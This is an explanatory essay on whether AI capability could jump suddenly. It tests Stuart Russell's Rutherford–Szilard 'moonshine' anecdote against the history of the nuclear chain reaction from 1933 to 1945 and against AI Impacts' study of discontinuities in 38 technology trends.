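# Sudden jumps in AI capability, and the claim that an "impossible" problem can be solved in hours

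## The claim that an "impossible" problem can be solved in hours

Most people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) assume that it will continue at about its past pace. Others object that one new idea can break the trend, and that not even experts see such an idea coming. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, made this objection in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that the time between an authority's verdict of "impossible" and the insight that overturns it may sometimes be "measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours".

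His example comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, by the usual account, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction, the process behind reactors and atomic bombs.

### The exchange of 2014

Russell was writing for Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. He was replying to a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) complained that talk of machines taking over the world was a kind of religion that its believers had added to a useful field of engineering. Edge lists eighteen people who joined the discussion, including Russell and the two men he mentions in his reply, Rodney Brooks and Nathan Myhrvold.

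Brooks is a roboticist whose former company, iRobot, makes the Roomba floor cleaner. His essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub carried three days before the Edge discussion opened, argues that a malevolent machine would take thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries" to build. The software of 2014 could learn to pick out cats in a video, but it didn't know what a cat is, had no goals of its own and couldn't explain how it knew what it knew. A malevolent machine would need all three capacities, along with hands that could outdo human hands and enough understanding of people to outwit them. Brooks compared the problem to aviation, where winged aircraft had existed for well over a hundred years before researchers got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. The researchers succeeded by working out the mathematics of the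 stall, and faster computers only helped.

In the same essay, though, Brooks called the time scale of AI "a completely open question". He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates looked no different from the non-experts', and the predictions tended strongly to fall 15 to 25 years after they were made. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, which seems to apply equally to his own guess of centuries.

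Russell credited Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, with the phrase "miracle of understanding", meaning the step that turns an impossible thing into a possible one. GeekWire reported that at a 2025 event for Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary, Myhrvold said AI could not yet form a new abstract concept, give it meaning and reason about it. He said that would take "at least one miracle", and that at various times he had thought the number was three to five.

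Russell wrote that his example does not prove AI will be the end of the world. He asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. He also rejected arguments on his own side of the debate that bluntly apply Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) or that assume machines will spontaneously develop consciousness and evil intent. He worried about a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective.

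### The version in *Human Compatible*

Russell made a stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on AI for general readers. He wrote that the task of getting energy out of the nucleus had passed "from impossible to essentially solved" within a single day, whereas his earlier Edge reply had claimed only that it took hours to reach an understanding. The dates he goes on to give in the book fit the earlier wording better. Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor in the following year, and the first patent for a nuclear weapon came in 1939, in France.

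He concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake". He compares AI researchers who deny that their field can reach its own long-term goal to a bus driver who speeds toward a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first. But he is cautious about dates in the pages around the story. He wrote that machines would need several breakthroughs to reach anything like superhuman intelligence, and that success was "quite unlikely" in the next few years.

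The two statements are compatible, because whether a bet is foolhardy depends on its stakes as well as its odds. Someone might think that human-level AI will probably take a long time and still refuse to stake everybody's future on that. So the moral is partly about prudence, and a reader who treats it as a forecast attributes a stronger claim to Russell than he made.

### What the argument can support

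In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. In 1933 the leading authority on the atomic nucleus said in public that nobody would get useful power from it.
2. Another physicist had the missing idea about a day later.
3. So a confident expert denial can come just before the breakthrough that refutes it.
4. Some experts on AI deny that machines will reach human level, or put the date centuries away, and they know no more about the missing ideas than Rutherford knew about his.
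5. Their denial therefore does not show that human-level AI is a long way off.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which has two weaknesses. Brooks named particular abilities that machines lacked and estimated how much work they would take, but he never said "impossible". Such an estimate can be badly wrong without repeating Rutherford's mistake. AI experts as a group didn't rule much out either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of advanced AI, replied to Brooks in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) and cited a 2013 survey of the field's most-cited authors. Their median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, and 2050 for a 50% chance, of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Russell's argument applies to people who were more certain than that.

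People also read two quite different conclusions into the story. On the weak reading, an expert's denial is poor evidence that the wait will be long. On the strong reading, AI is likely to arrive suddenly. Some arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how far apart they are. Suppose that before hearing from any expert one gives a certain breakthrough a 1% chance of arriving this year. Then an expert says it will not happen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

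$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{breakthrough this year})}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{no breakthrough this year})}$$

If experts can't see a breakthrough coming, and 95% of the time deny that one is close whether or not it is, the fraction equals 1 and the chance stays at 1%. If they have foresight, and deny it only 10% of the time when a breakthrough is close, the chance drops to about 0.1%. The weak reading is that the fraction is near 1. The strong reading requires a large starting chance instead of 1%, and we can't learn from the events of September 1933 how large that chance is for AI.

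The story does not fully support the weak reading either. A single case shows only that the numerator of the fraction is above zero. To think it is nearly as large as the denominator, one needs a reason why experts would fail to see a breakthrough that is close. MIRI's reason was that not knowing how to do a thing is different from knowing that it cannot be done. Someone in 1850 who looked back over the failed attempts at heavier-than-air flight had fair grounds to doubt that it would come within sixty years, but no grounds to be confident that it was centuries away. That confidence would have required a good theory of flight, and anyone who had one would have been close to building an aircraft. For the same reason, nobody can justifiably announce that the breakthrough is near. MIRI added that we may stand where an observer of flight stood in 1750. Lanier had made a similar point against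 the optimists, arguing that a traveller who knows he is speeding up still cannot say when he will arrive if he does not know how far he has to go.

The strong reading needs a base rate, meaning how often such events have happened in comparable past cases. An anecdote cannot provide one, especially if people remember it because of how it ended. People remember Rutherford's remark because it was proved wrong so fast. Physicists who denied that anyone would build a perpetual-motion machine have been right so far, but people don't retell those predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had set off much of the 2014 debate, granted in a passage that MIRI quotes that a problem that looks hopeless sometimes has a surprisingly simple solution, but he added that the reverse is probably more common. That is only an opinion about the base rate, though Bostrom had no wish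 to play the risk down.

In an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, Brooks wrote that it took thirty years to get from backpropagation to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI. Backpropagation trains neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it. During those years, many researchers were sure that the approach had no future. "They were wrong," Brooks wrote, "but it would not have been surprising if they had been right". This history supports the weak reading, but the thirty-year wait counts against the strong one.

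In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) retold the story, this time with sixteen hours between the physicists' "never" and the solution, but said he did not think the same could happen with AI, "because we need more than one breakthrough". To see why the number matters, suppose that each missing idea has a 10% chance of being found in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of finding everything within a year is then 10% if one idea is missing, 0.1% if three are missing, and 0.001% if five are missing (the top of Myhrvold's range). Over ten years, the chance rises to about 28% for three ideas and 12% for five. Needing several breakthroughs therefore makes an overnight solution very unlikely, but a fairly quick one is still possible. Assuming independence could make these estimates too low, since finding one idea may show researchers where to look for the next, or too high,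 since it may show them that they need another.

### Breakthroughs, jumps and speed

A breakthrough is a new idea or method that makes something possible. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance well ahead of the earlier trend on the same measure. Either can occur without the other. A company may produce a jump by spending ten times as much as usual on an old method, and a breakthrough may be published decades before it affects any measure.

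Identifying a jump in capability requires a way to measure it. In AI this is often a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40 and has been rising by 4 points a year. On that trend, the best score a year later would be 44, but a new system scores 80. Going from 44 to 80 at the old rate would have taken another nine years, so the jump is nine years ahead of trend.

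Whether a score appears to jump can depend on what it is plotted against. Many of the systems in question are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. If a laboratory trains a language model with far more compute than anyone has used before, the model's score may be far above the trend when plotted against date but exactly on the trend when plotted against compute. The score would then surprise only people who didn't know how much compute the laboratory had used.

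People use "discontinuity" and "sudden" to mean three different things, and much of the argument about AI comes from confusing them. One is the break from trend just described, and another is a fast trend. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years without ever departing from its trend. Neil Gershenfeld, another of the essayists whom MIRI excerpts, thought that people were seeing this in AI in 2015. The early doublings go unnoticed because the numbers are small, and the later ones look like a revolution, but all the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic plot, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. He wrote that such progress can look discontinuous to people who have not been following it.

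The remaining sense is a short time on the calendar, which is what Russell meant by "hours". It implies nothing about a trend, since a task that takes an afternoon may be exactly as quick as last year's progress led everyone to expect. Szilard's idea came fast and was a breakthrough, but it was not a jump on any measure of nuclear power, because nobody could release more energy from an atom the evening after his walk than the evening before.

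Russell said that going from an idea to a working system took five or six years in the nuclear case, which fits the date of Szilard's fission experiment, March 1939, though that experiment did not yet achieve a self-sustaining reaction. He called this "an incredibly short time" and said that if superintelligent AI were five or six years away, researchers would not have worked out how to control it by then. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a problem being solved in hours, since even a few years' warning would be too little.

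The length of the delay in AI would depend on what the new idea needs. Szilard had a principle but no material to test it with. According to Brooks, deep learning needed further scientific ideas after backpropagation, as well as server farms and data sets that had not existed before. An idea that ran on existing computers and data would not have to wait for new ones, and its inventors could find out within weeks whether it worked.

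## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

In a nuclear chain reaction, each reaction in an atomic nucleus releases particles that cause more reactions of the same kind. The rate of reactions stays steady in a running reactor and grows in an atomic bomb. In September 1933 physicists knew of no material that could sustain a chain reaction. They set off nuclear reactions one at a time by firing particles at a target, and Ernest Rutherford was referring to that method when he used the word "moonshine".

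### What Rutherford said

Rutherford spoke on 11 September at the Leicester meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science and reviewed 25 years of work on turning one element into another. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints the next day's Times report. Rutherford said that a proton might release far more energy than it carried, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He called the process poor and inefficient, and said that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine.

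Other versions of Rutherford's remark differ. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, quotes him as limiting it to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has only "the merest moonshine". In *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), the Otago Daily Times printed a cable reporting that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The short versions make a judgement about one method in 1933 sound like a law of nature.

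As a judgement about that method it was sound. A year earlier John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, had used high voltage to fire protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium. A lithium nucleus that took a direct hit split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is the energy that an electron gains in crossing one volt, and the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few of them per molecule. But only about one proton in 100 million scored a hit. If each proton carries 1 MeV, the balance is

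$$\frac{\text{energy out}}{\text{energy in}} \approx \frac{17\ \text{MeV}}{10^{8} \times 1\ \text{MeV}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

The experimenter gets back about one part in six million of the energy put in. To break even, one proton in 17 would have to hit a nucleus. Nobody can aim at a single nucleus, and protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged. A proton that misses loses its energy to the electrons in the target. Backreaction compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN particle laboratory.

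The Associated Press asked several experts about the speech. Isidor Rabi and two chemists agreed with it, but H. H. Sheldon, who chaired physics at New York University, did not believe that physicists had discovered their last new principle. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and planned to keep trying.

Scientists had been arguing about atomic energy for thirty years by 1933, and the forecasts that Badash and colleagues collected ranged from soon to never. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston said that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. The same year the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought atomic energy was certain to come, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist, expected travel to the moon to come first. Robert Millikan, the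 head of Caltech, was convinced that the creator had built some "foolproof elements" into the world that would keep people from doing it great physical damage.

### Whether he meant it

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford did not believe his own dismissals. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release nuclear energy, foresaw a terrible weapon, and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" it.

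Some evidence suggests that Rutherford thought the energy of the atom might one day be released. At a wartime public meeting in 1916, he hoped that nobody would learn to release it until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also attributes this fear to him. Around 1930 he privately told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might some day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this seriously, though Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether Rutherford was expressing an intuition or just chatting.

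Other evidence suggests that he was not misleading the public. He privately told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly. In a public lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, "if only a method could be found" of making them in quantity using little energy. He is unlikely to have told an audience what was missing if he wanted to hide the route to atomic power.

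Jenkin seems to be right that Rutherford did not rule out every way of getting nuclear energy. His claim that Rutherford deliberately concealed his views is much harder to believe. Rutherford probably meant what he said about protons, and he became more open-minded about neutrons as experiments showed what they could do.

### Why a chain changes the result

James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, had identified the neutron in 1932. It has about the mass of a proton but no charge, so nuclei don't repel it, and even a slow neutron can enter one. A neutron that misses one nucleus keeps most of its energy as it travels to the next.

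Neutrons alone did not solve the energy problem, though. Physicists made them by firing alpha particles (helium nuclei) at beryllium, and most of the alpha particles missed, just as the protons did, so Rutherford's complaint applied to the neutron source too. It would no longer apply if each reaction supplied the neutrons for the next, because nobody would have to use energy to make them. Europhysics News (2011) likewise says that Rutherford's statement is true of a single reaction and that only a chain reaction changes the situation.

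How a chain behaves depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. One starting reaction leads to k reactions in the next generation, k² in the one after, and in general

$$N_n = k^n$$

in generation n. If k is 2, the number doubles each time, and after 80 doublings it is 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. That many uranium atoms weigh nearly half a kilogram. The growth is very uneven. At the 200 MeV that a splitting uranium nucleus turned out to release, the reactions of the fortieth generation give about 35 joules, as much as a 35-watt lamp uses in a second. Those of the eightieth give as much as roughly 9,000 tonnes of TNT.

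If k is below 1, every chain dies out. The average number of reactions from one start, counting the first, is then

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

which comes to 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. An experimenter who gradually improves a pile of material from 0.9 to 0.99 sees its output grow tenfold and then settle. If he improves it by the same amount again, to 1.08, the output never settles. The quantity that he controls has risen smoothly throughout, and only the result has changed abruptly.

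### One day or several weeks

Leo Szilard had fled Germany when the Nazis came to power and was living in a London hotel. He recalled that the idea came to him at a traffic light on Southampton Row, while he was brooding over the report of Rutherford's speech. Istvan Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual version, in which Szilard had just read The Times.

Szilard gave two accounts with different timings, according to the historian Lisa Jardine in *A Point of View*. In one, he read the newspaper on 12 September and had the idea immediately. In the other, he thought about the problem for weeks, in his room and on long walks, and found the answer in early October. Jardine prefers the October account, partly because Szilard also said that a heavy cold had kept him away from the speech on 11 September, which makes it less likely that he was out walking the next morning. She admits that this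 is surmise.

Badash and colleagues give a third order of events, which would make a gap of only one day between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea very unlikely. In their telling, the speech annoyed Szilard so much that he went to Cambridge and proposed a chain reaction to Rutherford in person, without neutrons. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. On paper, each alpha particle yields two. But if only one proton in 100 million hits a lithium nucleus, k can't be more than about two in 100 million, even if every alpha particle knocks out a proton. Rutherford was so irritated that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out. The historians suggest that this reception may have turned Szilard from charged particles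 to neutrons, in which case the neutron idea came after the visit.

In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller remembered hearing Rutherford ridicule nuclear energy for more than twenty minutes, and he came to believe that Szilard was the target. As Teller recalled, Rutherford argued that it is very hard to get nuclei close to each other. This is a good objection to Szilard's first scheme, but it doesn't apply to neutrons.

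The surviving documents establish only the latest date by which Szilard had the idea. He began filing patent applications on the subject in March 1934, so he had it within six months of the speech. Stuart Russell's "hours" is possible, but a few weeks fits the evidence at least as well.

UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, an exhibit drawn from Szilard's papers, quotes him recalling his idea that if somebody could find an element that absorbs one neutron and gives off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He added that he did not see at the time how to find such an element or what experiments that would take.

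### The secret patent

Szilard set out his ideas of 1934 and 1935 in British patent 630,726, "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements". He completed the text in April 1935 and assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret. It was not published until 1949.

His chain reaction was to use particles that had no positive charge and were as heavy as a proton or some multiple of it. The neutron fits this description, but his main example also needed pairs of neutrons bound together as one particle. In that example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a pair and emits a single neutron, then a beryllium nucleus absorbs the single neutron and emits another pair. Nobody had observed such a pair, or the bound group of four neutrons that he relied on in the final text. Even if the pairs had existed, each reaction would have led to only one more, so k could not have exceeded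 1, and any loss of neutrons would have ended the chain. The two steps together would have released about 3.3 MeV, a sixtieth of what a splitting uranium nucleus releases.

Szilard also described the right pattern, a branching chain in which beryllium absorbs one ordinary neutron and emits two. But this reaction absorbs about 1.7 MeV of energy each time, so the neutrons would soon have been too slow to continue it. He wrote that he could make the process work if he knew which elements behaved as required, and then designed a reactor with a heat exchanger and a turbine, without knowing what would fuel it.

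Szilard came closest to the truth in a passage of his March 1934 patent application that did not appear in the issued patent. He considered chains of ordinary neutrons alone, in elements whose nuclei would release energy if they broke apart, and gave uranium and thorium as examples. He chose them because both emit alpha particles, but that does not show that a neutron will split them. Thorium turned out to split only under fast neutrons.

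Szilard deserves some defence. The masses of helium and beryllium published at the time implied that the beryllium reaction would release energy, so the mistake lay in other people's measurements. Rutherford had proposed in 1920 that neutral particles heavier than the neutron might exist. Some of what looks like confusion in the patent may be good drafting, since a careful inventor words a patent broadly so that rivals can't get round it. Szilard also listed uranium, along with beryllium and bromine, among the most likely elements. The physicists who brushed him off did so because they doubted that anyone could get energy out of the nucleus at all, not because they had found errors in his secret patent.

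Szilard looks more reasonable given all this, but his device was no more workable. He listed uranium for a reason that had little to do with why it works, and he had no evidence for any candidate. Hargittai says Szilard lacked the money for a systematic search, and the British physicists he approached showed no enthusiasm for one.

Jardine correctly writes that the patent clearly described the use of chain reactions to create explosions, but it did not describe an atomic bomb. Szilard stated that if the material was thicker than a critical value, "I can produce an explosion", which is the principle of a bomb. He couldn't supply a substance with a critical thickness, or any reason to think that the reaction would run fast enough to explode before the material blew itself apart.

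By the end of 1938 Szilard himself had given up. His latest candidate, the metal indium, had failed, and in December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month two chemists in Berlin found the reaction he had been looking for. On 26 January 1939 Szilard sent a telegram to reinstate the patent, according to an editorial note in his *Reminiscences*.

### Fission: produced in 1934, recognised in 1938

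Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces. Physicists had been causing it for more than four years before they recognized it.

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. Uranium, the heaviest element then known, gave off a surprising variety of radiation. The group supposed that the uranium was absorbing neutrons and turning into new, heavier elements. Fermi thought it too early to claim this, but the Italian press reported it as fact. Much of the radiation actually came from fragments of uranium atoms that had split.

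The chemist Ida Noddack proposed that explanation in the same year. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. Between 1935 and 1938, the best radiochemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products from uranium and mistook ten of them for new heavy elements.

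Badash and colleagues point out that physicists already knew the masses of nuclei well enough to see that splitting a heavy one would release energy, but nobody seems to have pursued the idea. Most earlier experiments had only chipped small pieces off a nucleus. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a product thought to be radium was really barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium. They called the conclusion "a drastic step" that went against all previous experience in nuclear physics, and they left open the possibility that coincidences had misled them.

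The explanation came quickly. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, discussed his letter with her nephew Otto Frisch at Christmas. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that wobbles when it absorbs an extra neutron. If the drop stretches far enough, the electric repulsion between its two ends overcomes the surface tension and it breaks at the neck. They calculated the energy released from the lost mass and, separately, from the repulsion of the fragments, and both methods gave about 200 MeV. On 3 January 1939 Frisch explained the idea to Niels Bohr, who struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Frisch detected the fragments ten days later.

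In January 1936 Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy, speaking of practical nuclear energy, that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". This is a better example of expert error than Rutherford's speech, because Bohr knew about slow neutrons, he was discussing nuclear energy in general, and Fermi's group had already produced fission in the laboratory. It makes a less exciting story, though, because the error took three years to show.

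The closest example of an "impossible" result being understood within hours comes from Berkeley. Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper at the barber's and rushed out before his haircut was finished. When he told Robert Oppenheimer, Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later Alvarez showed him the pulses of the fission fragments on an oscilloscope. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that neutrons should come out as well, and soon he was talking of power plants and bombs. His expertise had led him to the wrong answer, and he changed his mind after seeing an experiment that others had already done.

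Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was an obvious next idea. By Ord's count, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had conceived of a neutron chain in the previous six years. Then Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer thought of it independently within about a week. Ord may be undercounting the earlier thinkers. John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had considered such a reaction since the years 1932 to 1935, and Joliot-Curie had speculated about explosive nuclear chains when he accepted his Nobel Prize in 1935. These examples strengthen Ord's conclusion that the chain reaction was easy to think of and fission was hard to find, so the field could have replaced Szilard's idea more easily than the discovery of fission.

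### Fermi's 10 percent

In early 1939 nobody knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility, and Rabi passed this on to Fermi, who had left Italy for Columbia. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of a book that warns against building superhuman AI, retells the exchange second-hand. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When asked what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it.

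Fermi had some physical grounds for doubt, although the retelling treats his doubt as a failure of expert intuition and questions whether he could have had any. Nobody had measured the neutrons yet, and those that emerged might escape or be absorbed by other nuclei without splitting them. Frisch also argued that natural uranium deposits would not still exist if uranium could sustain a chain reaction. This repeated Rutherford's point about the ancient planet. It was wrong because a deposit in the ground can lack the purity and arrangement that engineers give to a pile, which neither man considered.

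A 10 percent forecast is not refuted when the event occurs, since one in ten such events should occur. The difference between Fermi's word and his number is more instructive. "Nuts!" sounds like a denial, and a listener who heard only that would have counted Fermi as one more expert who called nuclear energy impossible. Rabi asked two more questions and learned that Fermi's probability was high enough to justify precautions.

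An experiment soon settled part of the question. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for neutrons from fission at Columbia and found them. That spring, groups in New York and Paris put the average at 2 or 3.5 per fission, on either side of the correct value of about 2.5. The multiplication factor is that number times the share of neutrons that go on to cause another fission:

$$k = (\text{neutrons per fission}) \times (\text{share that cause a fission})$$

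If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, 40% of them must cause another fission for k to reach 1. The required share is about 29% at 3.5 neutrons and 50% at 2. The measurements therefore showed that a chain reaction was possible, but left open whether anyone could build one.

### The first reactor

Natural uranium made it difficult to reach 40%. More than 99% of it is the isotope uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons readily split only uranium-235, which makes up the remaining 0.7%. Fermi therefore spread the uranium through a stack of graphite, in which neutrons slow down as they bounce off carbon nuclei. Impurities in either material would also absorb neutrons, so his team needed graphite and uranium purer than anyone had made before. They built dozens of experimental piles, first at Columbia and then at the University of Chicago.

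They assembled the one that worked, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a sports ground. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same website, lists 330 tonnes of graphite in 45,000 blocks, 4.9 tonnes of uranium metal and 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide. On 2 December 1942 Fermi ordered a control rod, a plank with neutron-absorbing cadmium nailed to it, pulled out another twelve inches. He predicted that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. Fermi then shut the pile down.

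The multiplication factor, k, was about 1.0006, so at 2.5 neutrons per fission, 40.02% of the neutrons were causing another fission. If the share had been 39.9%, k would have been 0.9975, and each starting neutron would have led to about 400 reactions before the chain died out.

When k is 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,150 generations to double, so a doubling time of two minutes implies that a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave a splitting nucleus almost at once, but about 0.65% come from the fragments later, often after several seconds. These delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation enough for a person to control the pile by hand. If k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.65%, the reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone, far too fast for anybody to react. Fermi knew of that limit and stayed well below it.

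### The bomb

A working reactor was still a long way from a weapon, but the weapon came sooner than physicists had expected. Badash and colleagues found that in 1939 most physicists thought the bomb, if it was possible, would be a job for the next generation. The first one exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

Money explains much of the speed. According to Ord, the American programme spent its first three years stuck in a badly run committee with few resources, whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times as much, and at its peak the project employed one American in a thousand. Separating uranium-235 from the chemically identical uranium-238 took about 60% of the budget. Ord writes that all five major powers knew about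 fission and the chain reaction and tried to build a bomb during the war, but only the United States had one when the war ended.

The work also needed further ideas. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would heat up and blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. The Americans missed this for two years, until the British told them to use fast neutrons. Other physicists had to discover plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium-238, and then find a way to crush it fast enough to make it explode. At least one useful idea came too late. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium, but after the war small groups got them to work with engineering that already existed, at about fifty times the efficiency of other methods.

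Russell has said that AI differs from the nuclear case because it needs more than one breakthrough. The nuclear case needed several as well, as the dates show:

| Step | Date | Time since Rutherford's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | 12 September or early October 1933 | a day, or several weeks |
| Fermi's group splits uranium without knowing it | 1934 | a year or so |
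| Hahn and Strassmann find barium | December 1938 | 5 years 3 months |
| Szilard and Zinn detect neutrons from fission | 3 March 1939 | 5 years 6 months |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 9 years 3 months |
| First atomic bomb | 16 July 1945 | 11 years 10 months |

Only the first step took hours or weeks, and it left open whether a chain reaction was possible. More than nine years passed between the speech and a controlled chain reaction, and the last four were spent on measurement, purification and building. A planner who knew the facts of January 1939 could have roughly estimated those four years. Nobody could have scheduled the discovery of fission, which chemists made while sorting radioactive products, with no plans for a power source.

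The five-year wait could easily have been shorter. It would have shrunk to about one year if Fermi's group had identified barium in 1934, or if Szilard had found the money to test uranium for extra neutrons. Hargittai reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun the search in Britain, because he thought the search might have given Germany the bomb first.

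## How often technologies jump: a study of 38 trends

Estimating how often technologies jump takes more than one story. Researchers at AI Impacts, a project founded by people from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, collected historical records of technological progress and measured the jumps in them. Katja Grace led the work, which ran from 2015 to 2020. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, book production and the strength of chess programs.

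Grace (2015) explained why the frequency of jumps matters for AI forecasts. If progress is gradual, a forecaster can work from how fast the field is moving and how far it has to go, but those measurements are much less useful if progress is abrupt.

### Counting years ahead of trend

The researchers took each new record on a measure, worked out how long the old trend would have needed to get there, and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

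$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since last record}$$

Because of the subtraction, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up the lost ground at once has not jumped.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which put it about 130 years ahead of that trend.

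For technologies that grow by a steady percentage, the researchers counted doublings instead of units. They judged by eye whether growth was linear or exponential. Under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they tried other curves only if the data clearly had another shape, and they accepted that a faster trend had begun only after two jumps in a row.

The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was 1,465 years ahead of the earlier trend in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but the jump did not count as robust because there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with.

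### The atomic bomb on two measures

Among the clear cases only one, an Egyptian pyramid, was further ahead of trend than the atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram. Early gunpowder, dated to the year 800, scores about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb, scores about 1.85 and dates from 1942. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scores about 4,500. In doublings, the progress before the bomb was

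$$\log_2\frac{1.85}{0.5} \approx 1.9 \text{ doublings in } 1{,}142 \text{ years, or one every } 605 \text{ years}$$

and the bomb itself added

$$\log_2\frac{4500}{1.85} \approx 11.2 \text{ doublings}$$

At 605 years each, those doublings would have taken about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000.

That figure is hard to take literally because it depends mostly on how slow the earlier trend had been. If we assume explosives improved by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the same data put the bomb about 3.8 million years ahead. Leaving out early gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years. The bomb was far ahead of any reasonable trend.

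AI Impacts suggests that the jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. It doubts the common explanation, which is that the jump came from the chain reaction, because a chain reaction either dies out or grows without limit. AI Impacts seems right, since a chain reaction is needed to release the energy but does not determine how much energy a kilogram holds. Even a bomb a hundred times weaker than the one dropped on Nagasaki would have been about 2,800 years ahead of trend.

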